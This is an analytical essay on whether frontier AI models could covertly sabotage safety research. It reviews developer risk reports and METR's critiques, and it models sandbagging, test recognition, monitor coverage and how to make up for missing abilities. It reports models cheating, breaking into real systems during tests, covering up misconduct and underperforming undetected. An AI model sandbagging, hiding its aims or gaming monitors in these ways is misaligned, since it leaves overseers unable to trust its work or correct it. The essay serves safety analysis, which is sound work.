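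METR still considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk of sabotage. It cited experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4, though the second reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's own conclusions covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which it had released by the time it published the report and which had shown warning signs of recognising tests.

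### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

By then Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It said it wanted to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements of whether each model had crossed a capability threshold. In the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6 in February, it kept the rating at "very low but not negligible". A limit of tens of minutes would have been hard to defend for a model with a 50% time horizon of nearly 12 hours, and Anthropic instead argued that the model had limited reliability on long plans and limited ability to reason opaquely.

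METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said that part of its confidence came from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. A developer doesn't have this kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied on its staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities.

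In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its previous models. Its assessment no longer relied much on limits to the model's general skill. Anthropic judged that the model's ability to deceive was not strong enough to invalidate the evidence from testing and monitoring.

A developer is safer if a model lacks the skill to sabotage research than if it only lacks the ability to hide the sabotage, because a model without the skill will fail even if nobody is watching. If a model can carry out sabotage but can't hide it, it will fail only if someone looks at the evidence and acts on it, and agents now produce far more work than people read.

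### The August 2026 report and what followed

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described the alignment risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected it, saying that "very low" was right. Seven weeks later Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. The Risk Report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic considers slightly more capable.

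Anthropic's first claim in the report is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and several of its later claims depend on this. Anthropic reasons that, for most routes to harm, a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, that many of these would be monitored, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that the company would then respond. If a model could disguise its attempts, Anthropic could no longer count on catching one and responding. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

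It argues separately that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and has some chance of being caught. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time. He is less sure they would catch a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. Such a model would have no plan to hide, so being bad at acting covertly would not expose it.

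Anthropic's assessments still include some testing of research skill. In a test called CoBench, the company asked models to diagnose the root causes of problems its staff had solved, leaving out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. But a model doesn't need to be able to replace the staff to spoil one of their experiments, so a score below 85 per cent is weak evidence that it couldn't.

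Anthropic chose the higher rating, "low", because it had become less certain, not because it had found that the models were better at hiding. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz considers "very low" misleading at best and leans towards "medium". He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but he doubts the value of some of the evidence for it, which comes largely from tests that a model might recognise as tests.

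Evidence published since August has made it harder to defend the claim that models' covert capabilities are limited. Part of the case for that claim was that models were weak at controlling what they write in their extended thinking and at completing covert side tasks. In its September system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at both. The model could still be poor at these skills if the other models are worse, however, and Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging or long-running deception by it.

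Anthropic went further in October, warning investors that misaligned behaviour could compromise its safety research and that its monitoring might miss subtle or diffuse forms. The warning appeared in the registration statement for its planned share sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk in such a document, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind. It does confirm that the company does not claim it can catch diffuse sabotage.

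METR also reviewed the August argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight and base it only on the internal version of the report. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's criteria

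Google DeepMind set its criteria in advance in its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines two "instrumental reasoning levels" based on both situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of one's own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches the first level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that it has enough of both abilities to significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. It reaches the second when Google DeepMind can't rule this out even with automated monitoring in place, such as a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought.

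To measure progress towards these levels, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), they reported no concerning level of either in the models of the time. They argue that a model that fails the tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. This holds if real scheming is harder than the tests and the model is trying to pass. If a model passed, Google DeepMind could no longer argue from these tests that it was unable to sabotage a project, but the pass would not show that it was able to. In November 2025, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either level.

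Google DeepMind's second level roughly matches what Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities, since in both cases the developer can no longer trust its monitors. The first level, at which monitoring becomes necessary, has no counterpart among Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic's April report implies that Mythos Preview may have passed an equivalent point, although Anthropic has not applied Google DeepMind's tests to the model.

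OpenAI has had no comparable level. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories", areas that might lead to severe harm but did not yet have thresholds. OpenAI also accepted that a model's lack of autonomous ability could be part of an argument that the model is safe even if misaligned. When OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in adversarial tests without being detected, that version of the framework had no threshold for judging the finding.

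### Developers as judges of their own models

Every rating above comes from a company that profits from using or selling the model. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have prevented three cybersecurity incidents, but US Rep. Casar objected in a letter from his office that nobody outside the company could evaluate that assurance while it withheld the logs. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches and resigned in October. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that the companies building the technology "aren't being nearly careful enough".

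The developers can answer that they have published results unfavorable to them. Anthropic raised its own rating, and OpenAI disclosed that its flagship model could sandbag undetected. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, so these findings deserve more trust than the reassuring ones.

Outside review has also changed what Anthropic published. An earlier version of METR's review of the Opus 4 report listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others. For that review, METR saw unredacted drafts and internal documents, interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. For its review of the August report, METR had only the report. Anthropic could veto publication of all or part of that review, although Jurkovic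 and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

METR has tried to avoid depending on a single company's account. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, METR ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that judged each company's situation as a whole instead of one model at a time. The companies still took part voluntarily and controlled what METR could see.

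### When a clean record is evidence

Anthropic has seen no covert sabotage, but successful covert sabotage would also leave nothing to see. A clean record therefore counts only in proportion to how likely the developer would have been to find something. If *p* is the chance beforehand that a model has a hidden dangerous aim, and *d* is the chance that an assessment would expose such an aim, then after a clean assessment

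chance of a hidden aim = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10 per cent. If the model is bad at hiding and *d* is 90 per cent, a clean assessment lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the model is good at hiding and *d* is 20 per cent, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. A developer that is 80 per cent sure the model is bad at hiding should put the chance at about 2.6 per cent, and two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is good at hiding. This is why Anthropic's first claim matters so much, and why even modest doubt about it could justify a higher rating.

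A developer's chance of finding a problem also depends on whether it looks in the right place. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March METR was reassured by that model's weeks of public use without a major incident, but nobody knew then that an early version had already gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test.

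Nothing suggests that the model hid what it did. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and nobody read the record for seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This search is much better evidence about break-ins than the earlier lack of reports. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would be no more likely to flag a deliberately weak experiment than an honest one.

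### Whether a model could fail the tests on purpose

Low scores on tests of stealth or reliability are weak evidence that a model lacks these abilities if it deliberately underperformed. Anthropic responded to this concern with several arguments in its report on Opus 4, and METR disputed some of them.

Anthropic had trained the model hard to perform well and thought this would make sandbagging difficult. METR answered that Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail to support that conclusion. If the training concentrated on short tasks, a model could learn to do its best on those and still hold back on long ones.

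Anthropic also doubted that a misaligned Opus 4 would gain anything by appearing unreliable, because it would lose access to important work and, with it, opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might prefer to hide its abilities, or to mislead researchers about long-term trends, while it waited for a better opportunity or a more powerful successor. The argument settles little, because both sides are guessing at the strategy of a model nobody has observed.

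A better reply to the concern that Opus 4 was faking its weakness is that reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have gone quickly from truly unreliable to both reliable and able to hide it. This argument was persuasive in 2025, but it depends on progress staying gradual. Anthropic has since described a large jump in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and its August report lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

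Anthropic's remaining reply was that it also monitored the model's reasoning in its tests of covert ability. To fake a poor result, Opus 4 would have had to recognise the test and decide to think aloud about its side task, without using its extended thinking for any of this. METR's point about instinctual reasoning applies here too, because a model may notice a test without writing down any reasoning.

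An experiment that Anthropic described in August gives some idea of how a model might respond once it notices that it is being tested. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue a high score by any available means. Mowshowitz quotes the finding that this model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating. Presenting them that way had hardly changed the model's behaviour before the training. The trained model had learned to give evaluators the result they wanted. It often explained in its reasoning that it was holding back for that reason, so anyone who read the transcript could have discounted its good behaviour.

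## Where the capability threshold plausibly lies

A developer that cites a model's lack of ability as a reason it is safe needs to know how much ability sabotage takes, and nobody has measured that. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR complained that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do by itself. In an earlier version, METR had also asked Anthropic to specify which abilities sabotage requires, ideally in a testable form. METR dropped that request after Anthropic revised its report, but still found few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

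The existing arguments imply four different answers. Researchers seldom defend any of them outright, and usually assume one while arguing about a particular model.

### A low threshold that agents have already passed

A harmful act can be as small as altering one number or stopping the search for a bug slightly too soon, which requires competence only at a short task. Agents have been competent at many short tasks for some time, so on this view they passed the threshold long ago. The view draws on Anthropic's description of diffuse sandbagging, in which a model takes "easy opportunities to act inept when they arise".

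Both premises are sound, but they show only that the acts are easy. Anthropic argues that to do serious damage this way, a model would have to underperform very often without failing more often or more badly than people would expect from its work in other fields. In April it added that the chance of detection rises with the harm. A model that rarely held back might escape notice but would do little damage. Researchers pay close attention to the quality of a model's work, so they would notice if it often held back severely.

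This reply holds only if researchers know how good the work should be, and they may not if the model has always held back. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by comparing a model's results across research areas, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure. Moderate underperformance could therefore slow research considerably without looking suspicious. Anthropic's own limit on the delay is a fourfold slowdown, which would make a one-week experiment take about a month.

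Training discourages sandbagging to some extent. Anthropic trains its models on many coding and machine-learning tasks whose results a program can check, and a model that held back on these tasks would lose reward. Anthropic expects some of this pressure to carry over to safety research, although it does not train directly on safety tasks. The pressure is probably weakest where no program can score the answer, such as when a researcher asks which of two ideas to try.

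The hard part of a one-off act of sabotage is choosing the target. If a project's conclusion depends on three of its 200 results, an agent that falsifies a result at random has a 1.5 per cent chance of picking one of those three. The low threshold is therefore plausible for causing delay and for sabotaging work whose importance is obvious from the assignment, but not when the agent has to work out what the conclusion depends on.

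### A high threshold that agents have not reached

Overturning the conclusion of a whole research programme is much harder. An agent would need expert judgement to see which results support the conclusion, reliability over weeks of work, and an aim that persists from one session to the next. If agents lack any of these, they are still below the threshold for this kind of sabotage.

In 2025, METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make Claude Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that take a person an hour. But it judged that even then the model would probably be far below the general ability needed to pose a risk of sabotage. Anthropic considers serious harm at least plausible once models roughly match its human research scientists.

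Neither organisation bases its figure on what sabotage would require. METR did not say how far above an hour the threshold lies. Anthropic chose its reference point partly because companies would probably let models that capable do significant technical work with very little oversight. A company that gave the same work to a weaker model would face some of the danger earlier.

How capable a saboteur must be also depends on how many experiments a conclusion rests on. Suppose a team believes whatever most of its experiments show, and each falsified experiment has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others. With one experiment, the saboteur succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With five, it has to falsify three, and its chance of success falls to 51 per cent. With nine, it has to falsify five, and the chance is 33 per cent. Sabotage is therefore harder to hide when a conclusion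 rests on many experiments, but a small project may rest on only one.

Shenoy and colleagues' experiment sets a rough upper limit on the ability needed to sabotage a single project undetected. Auditors did little better than chance against the experiment's human expert, so an agent that matched this expert would be above the threshold. However, the expert already knew the honest results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were well below this level, since they could not tell which objections to their own papers were fatal. To plant a believable false finding, an agent would probably need better judgement than theirs, but perhaps not as good as the expert's.

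An agent can also change a programme's conclusion without falsifying anything. METR criticised Anthropic for concentrating on how a model carries out experiments and paying too little attention to how it steers a team's work. If people follow an agent's suggestions about what to study next, the agent can lead them away from a promising safeguard in a few short conversations. This requires judgement about which direction is promising, but not weeks of reliable execution. Sabotaging even a large programme therefore doesn't require all three abilities behind the high threshold.

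### A threshold that moves with review

To go undetected, sabotage only has to pass the checks a company runs, and these differ between companies and change over time. This suggests there is no fixed level of ability at which agents become dangerous. The danger depends on how skilled the agent is relative to its reviewers, and it grows when people check less or delegate more.

METR relied on this reasoning when it objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research. METR argued that the complexity probably depends on the developer's precautions, and that 2025 systems might conceivably be capable of such sabotage if the developer took none.

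The same agent could be above the threshold when a monitor reads a tenth of its sessions and far below it when the monitor reads them all. In March 2026, METR urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100 per cent. Suppose a monitor detects 80 per cent of the hostile acts in the sessions it reads (an invented figure), and a plan requires one act in each of five sessions. If the monitor reads a random tenth of sessions, each act has an 8 per cent chance of detection, and all five go undetected 66 per cent of the time. If it reads every session, all five go undetected 0.03 per cent of the time.

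Better review raises the threshold for only some forms of sabotage. In the invented project, a recount would expose the false figure however skilled the agent was. It would miss a deliberately weak version of the training method if the agent reported the results truthfully. The relative account therefore fits falsification much better than sandbagging.

A more capable agent does not always widen the gap between agents and reviewers, because the model behind it can also review work. Claude Opus 5 found considerably more real bugs than Opus 4.6 had found less than six months earlier. If reviewers improve as fast as agents, the gap could stay the same, unless the two share blind spots. Anthropic says its precautions must improve at an accelerating pace as models become more capable, because a much more capable model with Mythos Preview's tendencies would probably pose a higher risk.

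The account is correct that nobody can locate the threshold from the agent's abilities alone, but it predicts little until someone measures an agent and its reviewers in the same setting. Without that measurement, a developer could explain any outcome afterwards by saying that review was strong or weak.

### A threshold set by the weakest ability

A chain of reasoning common in safety assessments is that sabotage requires several abilities, the model lacks one of them, and so the model can't do it. If *a* is the agent's level on each demand and *d* is the level that a plan requires, the plan is feasible only if

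min(*a*<sub>1</sub>/*d*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>/*d*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>/*d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≥ 1

If an agent's score is set by its weakest ability relative to what sabotage requires, an agent with twice the research skill it needs but only half the ability to hide its plans would score 0.5 and fail. Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels follow a similar rule, because a model must have enough of both stealth and situational awareness to reach them. Anthropic reasoned the same way in its April assessment. It accepted that Mythos Preview might have the other abilities it would need, and relied on limits to the model's covertness and reliability. If this rule holds, overseers can concentrate on whichever ability is weakest relative to what sabotage requires.

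The rule fails if strength elsewhere, or help from outside, can make up for a missing ability. The table lists some possible substitutes.

| Missing ability | What could make up for it | What it costs the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | An assignment that reveals which result matters | The developer also knows which result to check |
| Reliability | Many attempts and a vote among them | The extra attempts appear in the logs |
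| A stable aim | Notes or earlier work that a new session continues | Overseers can read them too |
| Hidden reasoning | A plan simple enough not to need any | Less control over the false result |
| Skill at concealment | A lack of review | Colleagues may not rely on unreviewed work |

An unreliable agent can make more reliable choices by taking a majority vote over repeated attempts. If it chooses the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority of 101 attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But a saboteur would have to run those attempts without anyone asking what they were for, and voting doesn't correct an error that most of the attempts share.

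Some evidence suggests that a model can pick up an aim from earlier work when it starts a new session. Anthropic reports that an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and that the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. The partner had written the earlier sabotage into the record, so the test does not show that the model would start sabotaging research itself. But a model may not need a lasting aim of its own to continue sabotage that has already begun.

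Most of these substitutes leave evidence that an overseer could find, so the ability to act covertly at the first attempt is harder to replace than the other abilities. Research skill, extra computing time and written notes help an agent do the work, but they don't help it hide the work unless review is weak. The strict minimum is therefore wrong as a general rule, but nearly right for covertness under good review.

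A more realistic version multiplies probabilities. Suppose a plan has five requirements, and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the first four and a 30 per cent chance of meeting the last. If these chances are independent, the agent succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the weakest chance to 60 per cent raises the success rate to 39 per cent, while raising one of the others to 100 per cent increases it only to 22 per cent. The weakest ability still matters most, but a weakness makes success less likely rather than impossible. Even a 20 per cent chance is worrying if one success would cause lasting damage.

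### Where current agents stand

Current agents clearly have the skill to carry out many one-off acts of sabotage. Preliminary results from METR suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their written reasoning switched off. The limiting factor is how well agents can judge which acts would matter and which would go unnoticed.

There is little evidence on how well agents can pick their opportunities for sabotage. In Anthropic's tests of this ability, Mythos Preview's best result was a success rate of about 35 per cent on a single task. An agent with that record would be a poor saboteur, but it would sometimes succeed. Developers can no longer rely on agents' incapacity alone to protect them from one-off acts of sabotage, although they can still expect most such acts to have little effect.

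Targeted sabotage is more demanding, and agents don't meet several of its requirements. They judge their own open-ended research poorly, and their time horizons at very high success rates appear to be only minutes long. They also depend on written reasoning for long plans, and Mythos Preview rarely completed a covert side task when it reasoned at length. Anthropic also says the model probably can't stay both coherent and covert for several months. What most limits agents is their ability to make careful plans that work the first time without revealing them in the transcript.

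These findings come from different kinds of test, so a flaw in one would not undermine the rest. They make it likely that the agents measured so far can't reliably plant a false positive in a well-checked research programme. There is much weaker evidence that they can't reliably cause a false negative in a single experiment that nobody repeats, because an agent may be able to do this just by using too few conversations or giving up on a method too early. The evidence is also getting old. Claude Mythos 5.1 has since ranked among the strongest models in Anthropic's tests of covert skills, and no public test shows whether the newest models can sustain a targeted project.

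Research skill hardly matters for diffuse sabotage. The agent must instead underperform across a great many tasks while keeping its overall error rate believable and its aim hidden. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview could do this reliably without being detected, even though the individual tasks are simple. The model's failure to keep a password secret supports that judgement, since a saboteur would also have to keep its aim secret in long conversations.

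But such underperformance may need neither written reasoning nor coordination between copies, and a model that does not write out its aim leaves less evidence of it. Whether a model underperforms consistently may then depend more on its training than on its general ability. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in adversarial tests without detection is the most direct evidence that at least one current model can do part of what diffuse sabotage requires. It does not show that the model could keep its error rate believable over months of research. Nobody has published a test of that, so the argument that current agents are incapable of undetected sabotage is weakest for the diffuse kind.

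### How suddenly agents could cross the threshold

Gradual progress in each ability can rapidly raise the overall chance of success, because a plan with many steps multiplies small gains. If a plan has 20 steps with equal and independent chances of success, a small improvement in that chance compounds 20 times.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
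| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

The agent's success rate on the complete plan rises from just over one in ten in the top row to about four in five in the bottom row. This improvement would look sudden if only the complete plan were tested, even though the failure rate of each step falls steadily.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long it might take to cut agents' failure rate per step from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The 50% horizon doubled at least four times in a little over a year, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. If agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, each doubling halves the risk of failure on a short step of fixed length. The cut would then take about 3.4 doublings, or roughly a year at that pace. This estimate is based on honest work, and agents could improve faster or more slowly at covert work. The assumption of a constant failure rate is also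 doubtful.

Progress on the abilities that limit agents has been uneven. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at covert side tasks but did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password and at acting rarely. Models have improved more steadily at judging the next step in a research session. METR noted that Opus 4.6 was much stronger than its predecessors at completing covert side tasks when it could reason in a fully hidden space, though Anthropic later told METR that faults in the experiments had probably inflated the result. The tests differ too much and cover too few models to extrapolate a trend in covert ability.

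Agents could also cross the threshold without becoming more capable. If a developer gave them a shared memory, stopped reviewing a type of work, or let them choose their own experiments, a plan that had been too difficult could suddenly become feasible. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply within months, so sabotage may be requiring less skill while agents also become more capable. A developer that reassesses the threshold only when it releases a new model would miss such changes.

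### Whether clumsy attempts would come first

If agents acquire these abilities gradually, some that are bad at sabotage might try it before any are good at it. People would see at least some of the failures and could respond before a more competent model succeeded. Anthropic made a similar argument about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server. It expected attempts by Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than they succeeded. In April, Anthropic argued that if sabotage needed many copies of a model, the first attempt to pass a complex plan between them would probably fail and might well expose the plan.

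The strength of this argument depends on how good an agent is when it starts trying. If *s* is its chance of success at each attempt and *d* is the chance that someone recognises a failed attempt, and it keeps trying until one or the other happens, then

chance of success before a recognised failure = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If *s* is 1 per cent and *d* is 10 per cent, the agent succeeds first only about 9 per cent of the time. If the agent waits until *s* is 30 per cent, it succeeds first about 81 per cent of the time, even though *d* is still 10 per cent, and reviewers get no warning from earlier, clumsier attempts.

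A coherently misaligned model might therefore decide that the risk of being caught is too great, and do nothing, or nothing noticeable, for many months. Anthropic accepts this possibility but considers it very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would expect a model with their limited covert abilities to make mistakes along the way that gave a warning. It is less confident in extrapolating from those models to the more capable Mythos Preview.

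Waiting also has drawbacks for the model. A developer may replace it with a successor that has different aims, and any useful safety research it does in the meantime makes later sabotage harder. To wait, a model must also know that it isn't ready, and Mythos Preview's mixed results when told to choose only safe opportunities suggest that models still judge this poorly. On the other hand, a model that waits can spend nearly all its time doing honest work, which is far easier than carrying out a covert plan. On balance, these considerations make a long wait less likely, but they don't rule it out.

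Another reply is that developers may train away the clumsiness without removing the motive. METR raised this concern about Opus 4. Anthropic had trained the model against the cheating that the company caught, so the model might have learned to cheat when it saw a chance and to be careful not to reveal it. Anthropic faced the same problem when early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up. It added training that rewarded the model for avoiding this conduct but not for completing the task, so that the model would gain no extra reward by doing the same things covertly.

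All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved model versions that predated some of its most effective training. Its automatic monitoring found dishonesty about such conduct, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. The precaution makes it more believable that the training removed the behaviour instead of hiding it. But the count includes only what the monitoring recognised, so it can't rule out that some of the behaviour was hidden.

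More capable models have so far shown more visible misconduct. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it did not check the two models in exactly the same way. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that stronger models schemed more in its tests. Apollo found it hard to draw clear practical recommendations from these results, and it expects the most capable models to recognise increasingly often that they are being tested, which makes the results less useful. These findings fit the prediction that misconduct appears before agents can hide it, but they are weak evidence about how an agent with a private aim would behave, because most of the cheating served an assigned task.

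It is also uncertain how much early failures would change people's minds. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be scheming, meaning that they are misaligned, seek power and plot against their creators, at about 25 per cent. He asked how far evidence arriving at various points in the future should be expected to settle the question. A single failed attempt at sabotage might settle it for one model if the transcript showed a deliberate plan, but an ambiguous attempt could be mistaken for another case of an agent trying too hard to finish its task.

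If an agent clearly failed at sabotage, developers would at least learn which ability it lacked. A plan written in its chain of thought would show that it still depended on visible reasoning, and a false result that reviewers rejected as implausible would show poor research judgement. Anthropic says that catching even a small percentage of targeted attempts would probably prevent serious harm, because it would then search for similar ones. That assumes someone follows up the alert in time, which OpenAI did not do before the attack on Hugging Face. A company under commercial pressure might also fix the visible fault and keep using the model.

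Diffuse sabotage is the kind least likely to give developers a warning. An agent that tried and failed to falsify a result might leave behind an altered file, but one that held back clumsily would just produce a run of bad experiments. Its developer would probably blame the model's limitations and might ask it to try again.
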